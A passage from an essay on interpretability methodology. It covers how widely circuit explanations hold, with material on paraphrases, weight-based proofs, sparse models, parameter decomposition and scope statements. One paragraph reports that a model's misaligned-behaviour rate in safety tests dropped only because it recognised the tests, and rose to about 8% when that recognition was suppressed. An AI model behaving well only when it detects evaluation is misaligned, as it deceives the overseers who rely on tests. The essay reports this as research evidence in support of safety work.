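1. Write nine paraphrases of the prompt.
2. Score every edge separately for the original and for each paraphrase, using EAP-IG.
3. Build a circuit of the same size from each of the ten sets of scores.
4. Run all ten on the original prompt and keep the one that matches the model most closely.

They measure the match with

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

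where $q$ is the prompt, $q'$ a corrupted version, $M$ the model, $C$ the circuit and $L$ the performance measure. If the model scores 0.6 on the prompt and 0.1 on the corrupted version, circuits scoring 0.4 and 0.8 both get 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. Like the distance measure in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, on which Wu and Barez based it, NDF (*normalized deviation faithfulness*) penalizes a circuit for outperforming the model.

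On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, circuits with 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had an average score of about 0.6. Without the paraphrases, the researchers needed 51.7% of the edges to reach the same score.

The 0.6 is somewhat inflated because Wu and Barez used the same prompt to choose and score the circuit. It also doesn't show that the circuit works on the paraphrases, since a circuit found on one paraphrase can match the model on the original prompt and still fail on the other eight paraphrases. Averaging the edge scores over all ten wordings did no better than using the original prompt alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may give too little weight to edges that matter only for the original.

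They also checked whether the ten circuits shared any edges. For one randomly chosen IOI prompt, they used nine other IOI prompts as the paraphrases and compared the resulting circuits with one from the whole dataset. Each circuit had 500 edges, and 66 appeared in all of them. Another 23 appeared in every circuit except the one from the original prompt, so a researcher who traced only that prompt would have missed them. The 66 shared edges are good candidates for a claim about IOI in general, but they make up only 13% of each circuit. Testing whether they are enough for the task would require running them alone on new prompts.

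### Rules for moving from one prompt to many

To test whether a model usually answers questions like the Dallas one in two steps, researchers could combine counting with predicted interventions:

1. Define the class of questions and draw a random sample from it before making any graphs.
2. Decide in advance what counts as a two-step route and what makes a graph too unclear to use.
3. Make a graph for every question in the sample, and report how many show the route, how many don't and how many are unclear.
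4. Use some of the questions to choose the features, layers and strength of the intervention, then apply the same settings to the rest.
5. Include questions on which the intervention should do nothing. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" features shouldn't change the answer about Oakland.

The third rule matters most when the method fails often, as it did on three-quarters of Lindsey and colleagues' prompts. Researchers can still leave out prompts for good reasons if they say so. Wu and Barez looked for features behind gender bias in GPT-2 small. From 986 prompts, they kept the 50 on which the model was strongly biased, then the 32 of those for which they could find a faithful circuit (NDF above 0.8). Removing gender-related features found in the best circuits reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuits. Because they report each filter, readers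 can see that the result applies to strongly biased prompts with a faithful circuit, about 3% of the original set.

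## Methods that aim at claims over all inputs

Testing more prompts extends the domain of a claim, but nobody can test them all. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. Some researchers therefore work from the weights, which are the same on every input, and try to explain the model without first choosing a set of prompts. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how harmful it is for an explanation to hold only on a narrow set of inputs.

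### Is narrow validity the main danger?

Some interpretability researchers would rather have an incomplete explanation that covers all inputs than a complete one that covers few. Their reason is safety. People want to know what a model will do on inputs unlike any they have tried, and an explanation that fails on those inputs can mislead them more than one with obvious gaps.

In an early investigation of arithmetic at Anthropic, a researcher ran language models only on arithmetic expressions and soon had the beginnings of an explanation. On the full training distribution, the same components turned out to do other things, often as their main function. The investigation was casual, but the later findings about head 10.7 and successor heads fit the same pattern.

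An example from chemistry helps show why a global account is more useful. Suppose several proteins compete for one binding site. We could list how strongly each protein binds, or which proteins block which others in a particular cell. From the binding strengths, we can work out what will block what in any cell if we know which proteins it contains. We can't work out the binding strengths from the list of blocked proteins, and that list may be wrong if a new protein arrives.

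Someone who holds this view might even prefer to train a small model on a narrow task rather than study that task in a large model. An explanation of the small model can cover everything it learned to do, as Palumbo and colleagues' account of their 2-SAT model did. But the large model may do the task differently.

Other researchers have largely given up on complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They think that goal is still far out of reach, while partial explanations have already been useful. They now pick a task with a measurable result and try the simplest methods first.

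Their main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The result concerns one model on one set of tests, which is what the testers needed to know about.

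Nanda, Engels and colleagues had expected classifiers built from interpretable features to generalize better to unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers, but they report that this was mostly false. So an explanation in terms of a model's internal parts doesn't automatically have a wider domain of validity than a simpler method.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim at fully understanding a network's mechanisms, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they do write. Demand has also grown for investigations into why a model misbehaved in a particular incident.

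A narrow explanation may be enough to investigate an incident, since it only has to be right about that incident and perhaps some close variations. But a monitor has to work on whatever users and other programs send to the model, so giving up on complete explanations doesn't remove the problem of scope.

### Reading behaviour from the weights

The simplest model to read this way is a transformer with one layer of attention heads and no MLP blocks, which Anthropic (2021) analysed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Leaving out the effects of position, two tables describe each head. Both have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

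- The *QK table* (for "query" and "key") gives the head's attention score from any current token to any earlier one.
- The *OV table* (for "output" and "value") gives the effect on every possible next token's logit if the head attends fully to a given token.

For a model with one head, current token $y$ and context tokens $x_j$ (which include $y$), the logit of a next token $z$ is

$$\text{logit}(z) = D(y,z) + \sum_j \alpha_j\, OV(x_j,z), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{QK(y,x_j)}}{\sum_i e^{QK(y,x_i)}}$$

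where $D$ is the direct effect of the current token and $\alpha_j$ is the share of attention that $x_j$ receives. The tables and this formula give the exact output for every input, so nobody has to choose a dataset.

Anthropic summarized such tables as *skip-trigrams*, which are rules of the form "if X came earlier and the current token is Y, make Z more likely". For example, a head might attend from "in" and "at" back to "keep" and make both "mind" and "bay" more likely. This helps complete "keep it in mind" and "keep them at bay". But the OV table is the same whichever word the head attends from, so the head also makes "bay" more likely after "keep it in". We can't tell from the weights alone which of these effects are useful and which are errors, because that depends on what people write.

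Skip-trigrams also leave out the competition for attention. Suppose a model sees only the strings ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and has to predict the last letter. No single earlier letter helps, since C leads to T after A but to F after B. So no list of skip-trigrams can solve the task, but two attention heads can:

1. One head attends to B if B is present, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C and writes T, or to D and writes F.
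2. The other head attends to A if A is present, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C and writes F, or to D and writes T.

If the head that attends most to B gives scores of 10 to B, 5 to C and D, and 0 to A and Q, then C gets 98.7% of the head's attention when it follows A but only 0.7% when it follows B. C's effect in this model depends on which other letters are present, just as a protein's effect depends on its competitors.

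Reading weights is much harder in larger models. Each token-by-token table for a GPT-2 head would have about 2.5 billion entries. A head in a later layer receives the outputs of earlier components as well as the original tokens, so these tables no longer determine what it does. McDougall and colleagues worked around this problem for head 10.7 by using idealized inputs, but they still needed web text to measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains (76.9%).

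### From a mechanism to a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of this kind to prove how accurate a model is. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs are few enough to run them all, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

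The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last. The models reliably copy all except roughly the seven smallest numbers, and only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of those.

To turn this into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues write a program that calculates a number from the model's weights, and prove that for any weights this number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. The program assumes that any part of the model the explanation doesn't cover does as much damage as possible, which they call *pessimal ablation*. A wrong explanation therefore lowers the bound but never makes it false, whereas S2 hacking can make a circuit look better than the model.

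A good explanation reduces the number of cases to check. Take the input 12, 49, 50, 30. The model is right if it scores 50 above every other answer, and once we multiply out the attention shares, each number in the input contributes separately to that comparison. If we ignore position, an input with both 12 and 49 can't be worse for the model than one with two copies of whichever reduces 50's margin more. So it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The proof assumes the worst case for position, which has little effect in these models.

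| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path | 61.0% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same simplifications, with a cruder bound on what they leave out | 0.0003% | $2^{22}$ |

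Checking the restricted inputs takes about four million times less work than running every input, and lowers the proven bound by less than five percentage points. The next proof takes another 16 times less work but lowers the bound by 25 points. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach for judging explanations found by other methods because it tests both their accuracy and their simplicity.

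A rough calculation with average values shows why a short proof can certify a lower accuracy than the model achieves. If the input is 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets 3.44 / (3.44 + 3) = 53% of the attention and the 49s together get 47%. Copying a number raises its logit by about 21.7 more than the others, so the logit for 50 should exceed the logit for 49 by about 0.07 × 21.7 = 1.5. But entries in the table for the direct path have an average size of 2.5, so a short proof that assumes they all favour the wrong answer can't certify this input, even if the model gets it right.

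The problem gets worse with more components, and Gross and colleagues consider it the main obstacle to applying their method to larger models. Suppose 100 components each add an unexplained error of size 0.1 in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1, but a proof that doesn't use any information about their directions has to allow for a total of 10, in case they all point the same way.

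These guarantees are certain and cover every possible input, unlike percentile bounds from sampling. They are averages, though, and a bound of 95.31% leaves about 790,000 inputs uncertified. They also don't extend to lists of five numbers. Gross and colleagues tested their approach on 604 more models with other list lengths, but each model needs its own calculation.

### Training models with few connections

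Another approach is to train models that are easier to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models that OpenAI trained on Python code. OpenAI forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

A zero weight supports a small claim about all inputs, that no signal can pass directly along that connection. When few connections remain, a researcher may also be able to list everything a component could affect. In one model, the circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has four main components, and it uses nine of their 41 connections to the rest of the network.

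Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in *dense* models (ordinary models with few zero weights) that predicted text equally well. To test a circuit, they fixed everything outside it at its average over the training data. This test is stricter than the one Wang and colleagues used for IOI, which averaged only within a template.

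The reference distribution is therefore broad, but the test prompts come from 20 narrow tasks. Gao and colleagues also checked what the components of the quotation-mark circuit do across the training data and found that only some had a single meaning there.

Their best evidence that an explanation extends beyond its task comes from a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for a single open bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. It did so without any ablation, on inputs outside the task for which the researchers had found the circuit, and dense models of similar ability made the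 same error.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

This approach requires training a new model, and sparse models are very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models, and they found it hard to keep their sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have also trained sparse models to imitate an existing dense one, but these results are preliminary.

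### Dividing up an existing model's weights

*Parameter decomposition* tries to find simple parts in the weights of an ordinary model. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that weights are a natural place to look for mechanisms if training writes the mechanisms into them. Older ways of factoring a weight matrix found some interpretable structure, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that the usual one, singular value decomposition, works on one layer at a time and can't separate mechanisms that share neurons. That paper's own method used a lot of memory because each part was as large as the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the parts much smaller.

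Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a new version to a whole language model. They write each weight matrix $W$ as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each part $U_cV_c^{\top}$ responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output, and $\Delta$ is whatever the parts leave out. A second network estimates how important each part is at each position in a text. Training favours parts that are rarely important, and requires the model's output to stay the same when the method removes any combination of unimportant parts, including the combination that changes the output most.

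The requirement about combinations lets us join explanations of single inputs into one that covers more inputs. Suppose parts A and B cancel out on one prompt, so removing both changes nothing, while a second prompt needs only A. If we keep only the parts each prompt seems to need, the joint explanation contains A without B and fails on the first prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues' rule counts both parts as important on the first prompt, because removing just one would change the output.

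They had trained their model, which had four layers and 67 million parameters, on a large mixed collection of text called the Pile. The method found 9,972 active parts, of which an average of 205 were important at any one position. The table shows the model's loss on new text when different parts are running, without $\Delta$. It also gives the share of the original training that the model had needed to first reach each loss.

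| Parts left running | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with the others partly removed at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With $\Delta$ included, the parts add up exactly to the original weights, and this equality holds for every input. The claim that about 205 parts are enough at each position is approximate, and Bushnaq and colleagues tested it only on text like the training data. The network that estimates importance was trained on the same kind of text and may be wrong on other kinds.

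Deliberate searches for damaging combinations of unimportant parts also break the decomposition. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Training therefore did not fully achieve its aim of a decomposition that holds for any such combination, though Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to these searches would be desirable.

The decomposition was good enough that editing the weights by hand predictably changed how the model predicts emotions. In this model's attention layers, the parts usually span several heads. If this is true of other models, a list of heads like the one for IOI may divide the computation in the wrong places.

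### Whether neurons are already good units

The effort to find new parts may be partly unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata found that at least 99% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

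The companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can describe neurons in language models briefly and predict when they will activate. Global accounts would then take much less work, because researchers could skip the decomposition and avoid its errors. But a neuron's description still depends on the text that researchers examined, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on BERT showed. One neuron that Tigges and colleagues describe responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, so a small sample of text could easily miss the tornadoes.

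## How to state the input domain of a claim

A description of a neuron, part of a weight matrix or a whole circuit depends on the text the researchers examined, so readers need to know what that text was. Several groups have proposed standards for interpretability claims since 2024, and these standards differ a lot in how much they require authors to say about inputs.

### Existing proposals

Joshi and colleagues want authors to name their *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it perfectly. "This head matters for IOI" doesn't name one. A possible estimand for that claim is

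$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; r \sim R}\big[\,m(x) - m(x;\, h \leftarrow h(r))\,\big]$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $x$ is a prompt from $D$, and $h \leftarrow h(r)$ means that the head's output comes from a reference prompt $r$. Anyone who writes this out has to decide what $D$ and $R$ are.

An author can name an estimand without specifying the prompts or the replacement values. One example in Joshi and colleagues' checklist, "logit difference change when patching MLP outputs", omits both. Two later items deal with inputs more directly by requiring authors to state what they varied, such as templates or ablation methods, and where the claim applies "and not beyond". The sample answer to the last item is English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, but not other languages, larger models or different tasks. This domain is probably too coarse, because when Wu and colleagues extracted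 circuits for agreement in the same model, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits hardly overlapped.

Joshi and colleagues also had an AI model compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. A reader could take about half the claims (53.5%, or 47.0% under a more lenient rule) as stronger than the evidence. The average for papers on circuit discovery was 64%. These ratings measure causal strength, for instance whether a paper wrote that a component "encodes" something after showing only that ablating it changed the output. They don't measure how often papers overstate the range of inputs, although Joshi and colleagues list this as a common pattern.

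In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) define a task as a dataset $D$ together with a score, so the definition includes the inputs. Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt from $D$. With their tolerance of 0.1, the circuit should outscore the model between 40% and 60% of the time. Two further tests check whether removing the circuit removes all the information relevant to the task, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary connections. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, the best passed two of the three tests.

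Authors must supply $D$ to use these tests, but they can still describe the task much more broadly than $D$. For example, Shi and colleagues introduce greater-than as a test of whether the model can do the task as it would appear in natural language, but every input has the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17".

Passing the equivalence test also means little unless the number of prompts is reported, because a circuit passes unless the data show a difference. If a circuit really outscores the model on 70% of prompts, a simple binomial test at the 5% level with only 20 prompts would detect this about 11% of the time.

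In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues choose the inputs instead of leaving the choice to each author. Everyone uses the same tasks, each with training, validation and test prompts. Researchers upload their circuits, and the benchmark scores them on private prompts. This protects well against tuning a circuit to its own test. But authors don't have to write anything about the inputs, and the benchmark mainly compares methods. A high score on its IOI task doesn't show how far a claim about one circuit extends, and the private prompts, which use new names and objects, differ fairly little from the public ones.

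Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, take their principles from the history of neuroscience. The starting point is that every conclusion depends on how researchers measured it. They then ask researchers to:

1. Treat the choice of neurons, circuits or some other unit as a hypothesis.
2. Separate the information a model contains from the information it uses.
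3. Separate the fact that a component matters from what it does.
4. Work out how the components depend on one another.
5. Find out what stays the same across conditions.

They also want authors to define precisely what they are explaining. Varying the prompts would fit under the last principle, but none of the principles requires authors to state the set of inputs. Hu and colleagues expect that an algorithm will sometimes stay the same while its components change. The reverse happened on the DoubleIO prompts, where the same 26 heads mattered but the published algorithm failed. Authors therefore need to report the inputs on which the components matter separately from the inputs on which the algorithm holds.

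Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, considers how a claim might extend to other models, whose components could correspond in function, position, the stage of training at which they appear, relations to other components, or place in the space of weights or activations. Trott compared heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. These heads consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, but not always in the same layers. So "heads of this kind appear early in training" is a better candidate for a general claim than "head 3.2 attends to the previous token".

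Researchers need a set of inputs even to decide whether two components share a function, but Trott mentions prompts only in a footnote, as a possible further dimension. Trott identified the heads by their average attention on ten English stories. The results were very consistent across the stories, but different heads might qualify on computer code.

### Constraints on generality in psychology

Psychologists have a similar problem when they generalize from a sample of people. They might test students at one American university and then report a finding about human memory. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, proposed that every empirical paper include a statement of how widely its authors expect the results to apply, and why. A methods section already describes the sample, which corresponds to the tested domain of a circuit claim. A COG statement adds the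 wider *target population*, which corresponds to the claimed domain, and gives reasons to think that the sample represents it.

The four topics of a COG statement also have rough counterparts in interpretability:

| Psychology paper | Circuit paper |
|---|---|
| Participants | Models |
| Materials | Prompts |
| Procedures | Ablation method, reference distribution and measure |
| Historical context | Model version and stage of training |

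One of Simons and colleagues' sample statements concerns bridge players who overestimated how well they would do in each session, although they accurately remembered their past scores. The statement extends the result beyond the game tested to other games of skill in which people regularly face the same opponents, because studies have found similar overconfidence in many tasks. It also includes a possible limit, that the full pattern might hold only for games that mix skill and luck.

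The idea soon spread to ecology, through SORTEE's *Is overstatement of generality an Open Science issue?* (2017), and to research on psychedelic drugs, through *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* (2020). The journal *Psychological Science* now tells authors to discuss constraints on generality, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Manuscript Structure, Style, and Content Guidelines*.

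Some evidence suggests that habits have changed, at least in that journal. *Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice*, an audit of 728 articles the journal published from 2019 to 2024, found a marked increase in what it calls inferential restraint. Practice in brain imaging looks weaker. Gard and colleagues reviewed 919 studies from 2019 and found that only 19.4% identified a target population, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*.

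These figures don't count COG statements, and the audit can't show that the journal's guidelines caused the change, since sample sizes also improved over the same period. The audit found limited progress in the diversity of participants. Authors apparently became more careful about describing the limits of their samples without doing much to widen them. Interpretability researchers have less excuse for not widening theirs, because writing a new kind of prompt is far easier than recruiting participants in another country.

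### Lists, rules and distributions

A target population of people is hard to define exactly. A set of prompts is easier, and authors can define one in three ways:

| Definition | IOI example | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | The 200 prompts in a file | Exact results for those prompts | Leaves open which other prompts count |
| Rule | Every prompt that the 15 templates can produce | Claims about all such prompts, and searches for exceptions | Gives no averages, because it doesn't specify how common each prompt is |
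| Distribution | A template, a name order and two names, each drawn at random | Averages and percentiles | The results change if the proportions change |

A list of inputs works well if it can include every case, as in Lindsey and colleagues' study of 10,000 addition problems. It can't for indirect object identification (IOI), where fifteen templates, two name orders and two different names chosen from 100 give 15 × 2 × 100 × 99 = 297,000 combinations, before counting places and objects. A reader who has only a file of 200 prompts also has to guess which of the prompts' shared features are essential to the claim.

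A template lets anyone generate more prompts, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a sentence from a novel counts as IOI. For that, authors need a rule for recognizing cases, such as "the passage contains one repeated name and one unrepeated name, and stops where a name belongs". People may disagree about where a name belongs, so two people should apply the rule separately to the same passages, and the paper should report how often they agree.

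Any average, including faithfulness, requires a distribution, but averaging can hide opposite errors. In Nainani and colleagues' tests, the IOI circuit scored 0.895 on the original prompts, where its logit difference in favor of Mary was smaller than the model's, and 1.285 on DoubleIO prompts, where it was larger. If 38% of the test prompts were DoubleIO and the rest were original, the average logit difference would be about 2.97 for both the circuit and the model, so the circuit would score 1 even though it doesn't match the model on either kind of prompt.

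Authors can avoid this by reporting results for each kind of prompt separately, so that readers can calculate results for other proportions. For example, GPT-2 small prefers John on 0.7% of ordinary IOI prompts and 23.4% of those that repeat Mary's name. Someone who expects one prompt in ten to repeat her name can calculate an error rate of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 23.4 = 3.0%.

The three definitions work best together. The rule specifies which prompts are in the domain, the distribution specifies how often each kind occurs, and the list lets other researchers check the published numbers.

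### The parts of a scope statement

The proposals above and the problems with the IOI claim suggest that a full scope statement should have eight parts:

1. *Model.* The name, size and version, and the training checkpoint if there are several.
2. *Inputs.* The rule that generates or recognizes them, the probability of each kind, the number sampled, and any filtering, such as dropping prompts that the model got wrong.
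3. *Reference distribution.* The inputs that supply the replacement values, and how the authors paired them with the test prompts.
4. *Measure and unit.* The quantity compared, such as the logit difference between two names, and what the authors ablated, such as whole heads or single connections.
5. *Average and tail results.* The mean, a high percentile of the error with its sample size, and the worst cases found.
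6. *Known exceptions.* Inputs inside the domain on which the claim fails.
7. *Inputs tested beyond the original set.* All of them, whether or not the claim held.
8. *Predicted failures.* Untested inputs on which the authors expect the claim to fail, and their reasons.

Authors are most likely to leave out the last part, which is probably the most informative. Unlike a list of past exceptions, a prediction depends on understanding the mechanism or the test, and other researchers can check it. Authors should also say whether each prediction concerns the components, the faithfulness score or the algorithm, since any one of these can fail without the others.

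### The IOI claim rewritten

The bare claim is "this circuit performs IOI". With results from several groups, a full version might read:

In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 26 attention heads reproduces most of the model's average preference for the indirect object's name over the subject's, mainly by directing attention away from the position where the repeated name first appeared. The claim covers prompts drawn at random from 15 templates, with two names from a list of 100, in either order, and only the subject's name repeated. The test replaces the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with their averages over prompts from the same template with three unrelated names, but runs the MLP blocks normally, so the claim doesn't cover how the model decides to produce a name. On 200 prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.12 for the circuit and 3.48 for the model, a faithfulness of 0.90. Results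 for single prompts vary much more. In a separate test that ablated connections and used matched corrupted prompts, the KL divergence from the model was above 1.65 for 5% of pairs and reached 8.83, and seven of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. Faithfulness is 1.29 on prompts that mention the indirect object twice and 2.59 on those that mention it three times, because the ablation hides the extra mentions. The same problem should arise with any other property that affects the model's answer but never varies in the original prompts. The position signal also depends heavily on the word "and" between the names, so the account may fail where another word joins them.

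Wang and colleagues couldn't have written all of this in 2022 because other groups produced most of the tail results and extra tests later. A scope statement therefore needs a date, and someone has to revise it. But Wang and colleagues could have included the model's higher error rate on prompts that repeat Mary's name, which they had already measured.

The rewritten claim also has gaps. Its average and tail results come from different tests, so readers can't combine them into a single error distribution, and it includes no figure for natural text. Readers of the four-word version have no reason to look for these gaps, which are easy to see in the full version.

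### Do scope statements become endless lists?

These statements could grow too long for anyone to read, because every new test can add an exception. Simons and colleagues therefore limit what authors have to mention. They ask authors to include boundaries that evidence or theory supports, unless these are obvious to almost every reader, along with conditions closely tied to the subject of the study and untested factors that experts might consider important. Authors leave out everything else and end with a standard sentence saying that they have no reason to believe the results depend on anything more.

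The standard sentence matters because it commits the authors to a claim about the factors they left out. In 2022, nobody had a reason to list kisses and necklaces as exceptions to the IOI claim. If the paper had included the standard sentence, the later finding that these objects are exceptions would clearly have counted against the claim, and the authors would have had to revise it. The statement would have been honest but wrong, which is acceptable for a scientific claim.

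Researchers can also often replace several exceptions with one, but only if someone has worked out why the failures occur. For example, "prompts that repeat a name other than the subject's" covers DoubleIO, TripleIO and many sentences that nobody has tried. The failures with "kisses" and "necklaces" are still unexplained, so for now each word has to be listed separately.

An abstract could state the input domain briefly and leave the rest to a table next to the code that generates the prompts. For example, it could say that on short sentences from 15 templates, 26 heads reproduce about 90% of GPT-2 small's average preference for the unrepeated name. Lack of space doesn't seem to be the main cause of overstatement. In Joshi and colleagues' study, wording that could suggest more than the evidence supported was about as common in the rest of the papers (52.9% of claims) as in the abstracts (53.3%).

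### Can authors shrink the domain after each failure?

More seriously, authors could protect any claim by excluding the prompts on which it fails. This happens in other sciences. *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, a blog post about an article by the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, observes that some researchers seem to remember the limits of their findings only when a replication fails.

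Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2018), in *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication*, argue that people often can't settle afterwards whether a replication was close enough to the original, because they can interpret the differences in procedure either way. They propose that authors state the limits on a finding's generality in the original article. Circuit researchers can do this more exactly than psychologists by publishing the code that generates their prompts. If a claim about indirect object identification (IOI), for example, fails on a prompt from that code, nobody can plausibly object that the prompt wasn't an IOI prompt.

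Authors should still be free to revise the domain. As Woodward points out, scientists usually discover the limits of a generalization after they have started using it. But authors should keep the earlier version and the failure on record, then test the revised claim on new prompts. Removing the worst cases and recalculating the score on the rest inflates it. Private test sets like those of Mueller and colleagues help because authors can't choose exclusions to fit prompts they have never seen.

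Researchers should also report what share of the prompts each exclusion removes. The dataset in the adversarial test had only eight objects, so leaving out kisses and necklaces, which sounds like a minor correction, would remove a quarter of the prompts if all eight were equally common.

A good revision to a claim's domain makes a new prediction. If the circuit fails on romantic objects in general, it should also do badly on prompts with a rose or a love letter. If it does, the researchers have learned something about the model. If it works normally on those prompts, the exclusion only records the two failures already seen, and the researchers have no basis for expecting the circuit to work with the next object someone tries.

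Cautious authors might instead make a narrow claim from the start, for example one that covers only the 15 templates. Such a claim is hard to refute, but it may not be important. Simons and colleagues leave it to journal editors to decide whether a narrow claim is important enough to publish. For circuits, authors could help by estimating what share of real cases the domain covers. They could sample passages of natural text in which the model has to choose between two names, and count how many fit the rule. If only one in a hundred does, a faithfulness of 0.90 on the templates doesn't explain the model's behavior on the other 99.
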